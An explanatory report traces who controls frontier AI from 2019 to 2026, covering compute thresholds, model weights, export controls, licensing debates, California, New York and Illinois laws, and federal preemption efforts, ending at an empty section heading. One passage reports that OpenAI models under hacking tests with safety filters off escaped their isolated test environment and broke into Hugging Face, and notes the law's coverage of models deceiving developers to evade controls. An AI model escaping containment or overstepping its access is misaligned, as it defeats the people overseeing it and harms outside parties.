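# Who controls frontier AI: from research question to political contest, 2019 to 2026

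## What control of a frontier AI model consists of

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this was the only way the company could be sure of complying. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, a US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

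Until about 2023, the question of who should make such decisions mainly occupied researchers and the companies themselves. By the end of 2026 it had reached courts, election campaigns, Congress and international summits. Control of AI is more like a set of separate powers, though people on every side talk about it as a single power that someone either has or lacks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* separates custody of a model, authority to release it, control over access, and the final say. Adding the decisions at either end gives six: whether to train a model, who holds its weights, whether and to whom to release it, what users may do with it, who can alter or stop it, and who owns the company that made it. Researchers also use "control" for a different, technical problem, which is how to keep an AI system correctable by people at all, whoever those people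 are.

### Frontier models, weights and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines frontier AI about as loosely. A law needs a more precise definition, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it.

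Legislators in California and Brussels both started from a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies to a model. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any further training the developer adds later. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold.

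Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But lawmakers are worried about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that. Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, which is one reason the European Commission can adjust its compute threshold. From 2027, California's technology department must review that state's definitions every year.

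President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to build a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no compute figure. A capability test measures the danger the government has in mind more directly than a compute figure would, but a developer cannot work out from any published text whether the order covers its model, so it has to ask.

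A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The weights of a closed model stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud provider. Users send requests and receive answers without direct access to the model.

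An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training code and data to themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who gets access, monitor what they do, or take the model back. The developer of a closed model can release its weights at any time, but the release is permanent. Sites that host downloads can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think would deter many casual wrongdoers, but anyone determined can find a copy that somebody saved.

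This loss of control is also much of the appeal of open models. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is partly the work of the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite three benefits: researchers can work directly with the weights, owners of sensitive data can keep it on their premises, and power spreads beyond a few firms and countries. A hospital or foreign ministry that runs its own copy of an open model would not be affected by a repeat of the events of 12 June. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays that small, restricting a closed model will be effective only for a limited time before a similar model is free to download.

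### Companies and agencies

Four American developers appear throughout this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok.

All of them need enormous data centres, and much of that capacity belongs to the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The roles overlap. Rozenshtein notes, for instance, that Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

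Within the US government, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models and depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. The law firm Spencer Fane places CAISI within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign networks and defends American government ones, so a model that is good at finding software flaws is of interest to it for both purposes. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, is primarily a customer of the developers, buying AI models for military use.

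### Who decides, and what could change that

The defaults in this table are those for a closed model from an American company.

| Decision | Who decides by default | What a government could use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a model | The developer, within what investors will fund and chip and cloud suppliers can deliver | Statute; emergency production powers over chips and computing |
| Who holds the weights | The developer, often on a cloud provider's servers | Export control; security rules in statute |
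| Whether and to whom to release it | The developer | Statute; export control; voluntary agreements on early access |
| What users may do with it | The developer, through its terms of use | Bargaining as a customer; exclusion from procurement; criminal law |
| Who can alter or stop it | The developer, with some leverage for the cloud provider | Export control; statute |
| Who owns the company | Its shareholders | Buying a stake; nationalisation by statute |

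Private companies have the power to train frontier models because most of the funding is private. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion of private US investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The figures cover different years and leave out military research, but neither problem is likely to close a thirtyfold gap. Public funding gave the US government a say in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet from the beginning, whereas it has to acquire a say in frontier AI afterwards.

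*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo by the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the US government's existing powers do not add up to a licensing system, under which nobody could develop or release a frontier model without official permission. Some of these powers go part of the way. The most flexible is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president intervene in industry for national defence, a term Congress has widened several times. One part of the Act allows the government to demand information from companies. Another lets it require suppliers to prioritise its contracts and, on paper, allocate materials, services and facilities as the president sees fit.

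LawAI describes how that could be used to slow training. The government might allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its conditions, or order the others to prioritise different work. LawAI calls this unprecedentedly aggressive, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the Act in the usual way, to increase and speed up production of masks and ventilators. A less coercive provision lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Companies could use it to agree on a limit to how fast training runs grow.

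It is unclear how many of the Defense Production Act's powers remain available. Most were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, and a bill in Congress would have extended them for five years. Money from the Act was still going to energy projects three weeks after that date, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), but this doesn't show whether the power to give companies orders is still in force.

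Custody of the weights looks simpler, because only the developer has them unless somebody steals them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft, but they doubt that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers. They also note that governments have classified threat intelligence that companies lack. A developer may therefore want the state's help in protecting its weights even while it resists the state on other matters.

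Export control also applies most naturally to weights. These rules forbid sending a listed technology to foreign countries or persons without a government licence, and they count showing it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A control on weights alone would barely affect customers, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that it would affect the developer's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers who would have to fix whatever alarmed the government. By LawAI's reading, the rules generally don't cover software that its maker has published without restriction, so export control is of little use once a developer has put its weights on the internet.

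Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of model release. At the first, no outsider can use the model. The next three add access through a single app, access for other companies' software, and permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular purpose. The last three all let outsiders download the weights, with fewer restrictions at each level. The developer chooses the level. SB 53 requires it to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model, but does not require anyone's approval. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

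Export control can nonetheless work like a licence. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein thinks the letter of 12 June was probably of this type. The legal basis is uncertain, because export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who only use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the rules to such use.

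Terms of use are the contract conditions by which a developer limits what customers may do. An ordinary customer accepts them or goes elsewhere. A government has more choices: it can bargain for different terms, make some uses a crime whatever the contract allows, or exclude a supplier from public procurement. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in early 2026, after an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the ultimatum also involved the Defense Production Act. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the wording of such limits matters less to a military than who interprets them. A supplier that can suspend service in a crisis based on its own reading of a contract has something close to a veto over an operation. In her account, developers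 respond that they cannot disclaim responsibility for what customers do with their systems. Both points hold for any closed model, since someone at the company can turn it off.

Control also includes the ability to change a model or turn it off, which outsiders notice last. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for all users at once, block an account, or withdraw the model, and a government that wants any of this done can go to that one developer. Cloud providers also have leverage because they run the machines, and The Cairo Review suggests they may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. No single party has this control over an open-weight model. Each holder can alter a copy, including by training away its refusals of harmful requests, and the developer's corrections reach only those who choose to install them. Publishing the weights therefore hands over four of the six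 decisions together: custody, access, use, and the power to alter or stop. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the licensor cannot see whether anyone obeys it.

Ownership matters because owners choose the people who make the other decisions. A US takeover of a leading laboratory would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution that could take years to resolve. The Cairo Review expects soft nationalisation instead, in which the state increasingly directs a company without owning it. President Trump spoke in June 2026 of public stakes in the leading laboratories, and the government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A small stake would not by itself let the government decide when a model is released. A government can also have influence without a stake. Beijing steers its private AI companies through registration rules for models, procurement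 and the allocation of computing power, without owning most of their shares.

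## 2019 to January 2025: from research papers to the first government rules

In 2019 a developer made all six decisions by itself, and few people outside the field thought that odd. The decision about whether to release a model was the first to become controversial. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the most capable version.

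### GPT-2 and the limits of withholding

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. It published the smallest at once and the others in May, August and November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI delayed the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The intervals also gave OpenAI time to study the effects of each size before publishing the next.

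Some of that study took place outside the company, by academic partners to whom OpenAI gave early access to the larger versions under contract. This was a forerunner of the pre-release access that governments now seek. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article, picked the most readable results and asked people to judge their credibility. Readers found text from the second-smallest version credible about 66 percent of the time, and text from the two largest around 75 percent, which was statistically similar to real articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found only a small gap between the two largest versions, so holding back the largest after the second-largest became public in August can't have protected readers from much.

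OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 about 95 percent of the time. A simpler detector succeeded only 76 percent of the time after researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which a forger could also do. On public forums, OpenAI found a few people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical skill, and no clear case of actual misuse. This is thin evidence that the delay prevented harm, because OpenAI was assessing its own policy, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that they could not see what state agencies or sophisticated criminals were doing.

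The nine months gave better evidence of how long one company can withhold something that others know how to build. Two students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that keeping GPT-2 secret was no longer workable. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

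### Access without the weights

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its servers and let approved customers send requests over the internet. Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement in *Structured Access* and argued for it. In Shevlane's account, a developer who shares the weights file reveals either too little for anyone to use the model or enough for anyone to misuse it, whereas keeping the model on the developer's servers lets people use it without having the file. Microsoft researchers had tried to find a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything, but users could find substitutes online.

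Structured access limits what users may do with a model and stops them from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It monitored customers and could cut them off. It did not want them to build open-ended chatbots, though it released its own, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

One objection is that all this gives power to the developer. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argued that open release spreads power less widely than it appears to, because someone who downloads a model can use it but gains no say over how others do. Nor do the weak necessarily benefit most. Even if anyone can buy handcuffs, it is mainly the police who can make arrests. The handcuffs argument has held up better than the hope for outside rules, since developers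 still set the conditions of access to closed models for most customers through their terms of use.

Partly open releases proved hard to control. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service in 2022, intending to release the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The licensing proposal and its critics

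On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his. He said Congress should create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). Under his proposal, the agency could also revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal.

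*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave a more detailed and more cautious version. The contributors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They argued that ordinary product regulation comes too late for frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

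Their proposal had three parts. Experts, companies and civil society would write safety standards. Developers would register with a regulator and tell it what they were building. The third part was a way to make developers comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority with the power to fine, to licences. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a drug. Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence to develop one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and the developer may already be using it internally. The United States similarly requires a certificate for experimental aircraft before anyone may test them.

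They thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other regulation looked inadequate. They did not recommend it for the models of 2023 and said it could be excessive for them. They suggested 10^26 training operations as one possible threshold. Training at that scale would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing, so the threshold would have exempted small companies and universities.

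Critics thought licensing would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who had co-written a widely used free software library for training models, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI models would do so "in unsustainable ways" and might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. He wanted society to be able to use AI to defend itself. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, from AI as Normal Technology, argued in its subtitle that licensing would benefit only incumbents, one of which had just asked the Senate to require licences.

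Anderljung and colleagues, who thanked Howard for comments on their draft, accepted much of this. They wrote that a licensing regime could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse it, and that industry could capture the regulator. They proposed countering centralisation with action on abuses of market dominance, subsidies to help smaller firms comply, and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. Their suggestions for preventing capture included waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry. They offered no remedy for the abuse of government power, but raised questions such as where to place the authority and what should check it. Their case for licensing therefore depends on a government doing several other difficult things well.

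Another criticism was that approval might not work at all. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell compared the proposal with drug approval, where a licence depends on experiments that meet a minimum standard. They concluded that a simple version of that model would suit frontier AI poorly. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves admitted that the tests a regulator would need were at an early stage.

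Congress never created the agency, so neither side's prediction about licensing was tested. Even without it, a handful of companies came to dominate American frontier development, mostly because training is expensive.

### Compute as a point of control

The proposed boundary of 10^26 operations relied on the broader idea that governments can regulate AI through its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explained that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Governments can therefore find the chips, count them and keep them from particular buyers.

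It could use that position to learn who is training what, to direct computing power towards some projects, or to enforce a rule. The mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss range from mild ones, such as reports from cloud providers on large training runs, to drastic ones. A chip might stop working unless a regulator periodically renewed its digital licence, or a training run might start only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The co-authors disagreed about which of these, if any, were desirable. They warned that the same tools could be used for surveillance, and recommended exempting small-scale computing.

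Better algorithms weaken this form of control every year. Sastry and colleagues argued that the most advanced models of each period would still need enormous amounts of computing power, so governments could still regulate the few companies developing them. Developments since then fit that argument, as the most advanced models are still expensive to develop, though open models are not far behind.

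A threshold fixed in law has been harder to defend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Sara Hooker, who contributed to the 2023 licensing paper, later called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training, and a developer can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model below the threshold may perform like one above it if its user lets it compute for longer on each answer. A threshold that took this into account would have to depend on how people use a model, which its developer can't know in advance.

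*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents a compute threshold as one tool among many, to be combined with tests of what models can do. Defenders of such thresholds had never claimed that they were sufficient. Lawmakers liked them because they were available. The United States had been using a threshold of 10^26 operations for most of a year when the European Union's AI Act, which set a lower one, came into force in August 2024.

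### Promises and a summit

The White House began with voluntary commitments, which required no legislation. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, promised to test their models for security risks before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, and to protect unreleased model weights. Regulators could not enforce these promises as they would a rule.

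Britain then hosted governments and developers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm, and several developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to carry out such tests. Later that month, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days, which raised the question of who would be accountable for a company's promises.

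The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that such arrangements let companies lead their own regulation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes a quick loss of interest among governments. By 2025 both institutes had new names, and the successor summit, renamed from "AI Safety" to "AI Action", struck many participants as a trade show. Testing continued despite the change of tone, and the American institute now operates as CAISI.

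### Executive Order 14110

Two days before Bletchley, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the US government's first attempt to make frontier developers disclose what they were doing. A president needs authority from a statute to impose duties on private companies, and Congress had not passed one for AI. The administration therefore used a provision of the Defense Production Act that lets the government demand information from industry to assess what the country can produce for its defence.

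The order directed the Commerce Department to use that power on developers of "dual-use foundation models." Until the department wrote a better definition, the term covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company that was training such a model, or planning to, had to notify the government and report who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. A separate provision would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their computing to train a large model.

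Developers had to report to the government but did not need its permission, so a developer could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day. But officials would now learn of a frontier model before the public did. Sastry and colleagues noted in February 2024 that no publicly known model had yet reached 10^26 operations, so the reporting duty mainly applied to future models. They also warned that a government file on every frontier training run would be an attractive target for spies.

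Republicans in Congress called the order an overreach, since the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence and was not written with chatbots in mind. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Cairo Review argues that the order still normalised the principle that the state has an exceptional claim to see what frontier developers are building. The Trump administration's order of June 2026, which provides for voluntary early access, supports that reading. It also suggests that an executive order can settle little, since the government had to start again with a request.

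### California's SB 1047

With Congress inactive, the first real legislative campaign took place in Sacramento. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with costly modifications of them. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It then had to take reasonable care that the model would not cause or enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a cyberattack. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

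An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue them. Employees who raised concerns would have legal protection. No official would have to approve a model, so the bill did not amount to licensing. Earlier versions had come closer, as they would have created a new state agency and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped the agency and the perjury penalty in August, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred.

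Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that "we are not certain of this". Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they feared for California's "innovation economy".

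Open models were the hardest issue. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, opposed the bill in a submission to its authors. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), also by Howard, helps explain why. It distinguishes releasing a model's weights from deploying the model in a product. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deploy, so rules on release would affect developers who publish weights but not the largest closed developers. SB 1047 regulated both release and deployment. In the final text, the requirement to be able to shut down a model covered only the copies its developer controlled. But the developer still had a duty of care after others downloaded the weights, even though it couldn't supervise how they used them. Whether that is a flaw in the bill or a fair description of the risk of publishing weights depends on how dangerous one expects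 the models to become.

OpenAI said it opposed the bill because it would slow innovation and because frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. AI Now Institute researchers treat this as a betrayal of Altman's testimony fifteen months earlier, although it was technically consistent with his request for a federal agency. But no federal agency was on its way, and OpenAI was opposing the only binding safety rules for frontier models that an American legislature was close to passing.

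The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. The first point is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, and Sastry and colleagues had made it themselves. But both points are reasons for a broader law, which the bill's opponents in the industry were not asking for. AI Now Institute researchers attributed the veto to "immense pressure". The lobbying was intense, but the veto message can't show how much it influenced Newsom's decision.

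Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Their work led to SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It left out the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty not to release a model that was too dangerous, so developers still decided whether to release their models.

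### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's last major step on AI. The rule created the first US export control on the weights of AI models. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but those restrictions did not cover a finished model's weights, which could be sent abroad as a file. In June 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had argued in a widely read essay that the laboratories were not protecting their weights from Chinese spies. The rule also divided the world into close allies, countries under arms embargoes, and a large middle group that could buy only limited numbers of chips.

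The control covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Anyone exporting the weights would need a licence, except companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The control also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced American chips, which would have stopped developers from avoiding it by training overseas.

The control exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because a rival could download the open model instead. Its coverage therefore depended on what open-weight developers, some of them Chinese, chose to release. Each time one published a stronger model, more American closed models would have become exempt. Rising training budgets, however, would have brought more models under the control. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the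 end of 2028, so a measure designed for a few exceptional systems could have covered dozens.

Chipmakers and cloud companies complained mostly about the limits on chips, and governments in the middle group resented their status. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The department objected to the chip limits and said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries, but it offered no argument against controlling weights.

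## 2025: the federal government and the states dispute who may legislate

Dropping the Diffusion Rule was consistent with a policy President Trump had set in his first week back in office. Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 required federal agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. The administration did not replace the reporting duty in Biden's order.

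A fuller statement of the policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, followed in July 2025. It treated AI as a contest with China that the United States would win by building faster. Agencies were to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and help American companies sell chips and models to allies. The plan kept a modest federal role in frontier safety, with CAISI testing models for national-security risks. It also recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, though it said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

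### Preemption and the ten-year moratorium

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress can expressly state in a statute which state laws it preempts, or a court can infer preemption because a state law contradicts a federal one. Federal statutes, treaties and agency regulations authorized by Congress can all preempt state law. An executive order alone cannot, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains, because it directs only the federal government's own work.

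In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to the year's main budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The clause exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws, such as those against fraud, that treated AI like anything else. Congress usually preempts state rules in order to replace them with a federal rule, but this clause contained none. If it had passed, frontier developers would have faced no state or federal safety rules written specifically for them.

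The House passed the bill by one vote. In the Senate, Republicans were using a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban so that only states that refrained from regulating AI could receive a share of $500 million in new broadband funding.

The clause covered much more than frontier models, so it drew broad opposition. States already had laws on AI-generated sexual images, election deepfakes and automated hiring. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

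That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. They tried again in November through the annual defence bill, but that attempt failed too. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

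### What three states require of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois used the time to pass laws on frontier developers. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls it the country's first law regulating developers of frontier models. A developer above the law's compute and revenue thresholds must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

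The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law's heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the bill in December, and the final text adopts California's thresholds and most of its approach. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in the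 state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois bill, SB 315, combines elements of both laws and adds a requirement that an independent auditor check whether a developer is following its own safety policies. The bill passed with nearly unanimous support and was on Governor JB Pritzker's desk in mid-June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). By October, Addicting Info listed Illinois, California and New York among the states that had passed laws on the largest developers.

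Under the three laws, a state can penalise a company only for hiding an incident, misdescribing its precautions or breaking its own plan. It cannot block a model because the developer's plan is weak. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the duty under SB 53 as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February, when the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

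A more serious case in July 2026 fell outside SB 53. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, when the models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state. Most incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Even when an incident must be reported, the report goes to the state government and not directly to the public.

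OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, after Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. Fifteen states then demanded more information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling it a public nuisance and accusing it of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine that a state can use without any AI statute. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If that is right, California had a law meant to keep it informed but still had to sue for information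 about the most important incident of the law's first year.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

After two failures in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A president cannot repeal a state's laws, so the order discouraged them indirectly in several ways.

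The first was litigation. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law regulated business in other states, conflicted with existing federal regulations or was otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to any money in a federal broadband programme that was not needed for building networks. Other agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no such law or promised not to enforce it while the grant lasted. The order used Cruz's method without a vote in Congress. It limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows, and courts have long required Congress to state the conditions on federal money clearly.

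The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law displaces state laws that make models alter truthful answers. The order's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, but Commerce also had to look for laws that compelled developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Those could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require disclosure.

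Finally, the order directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed law. The order does not prevent the task force from suing over a state child-safety law, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

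### Enforcement up to December 2026

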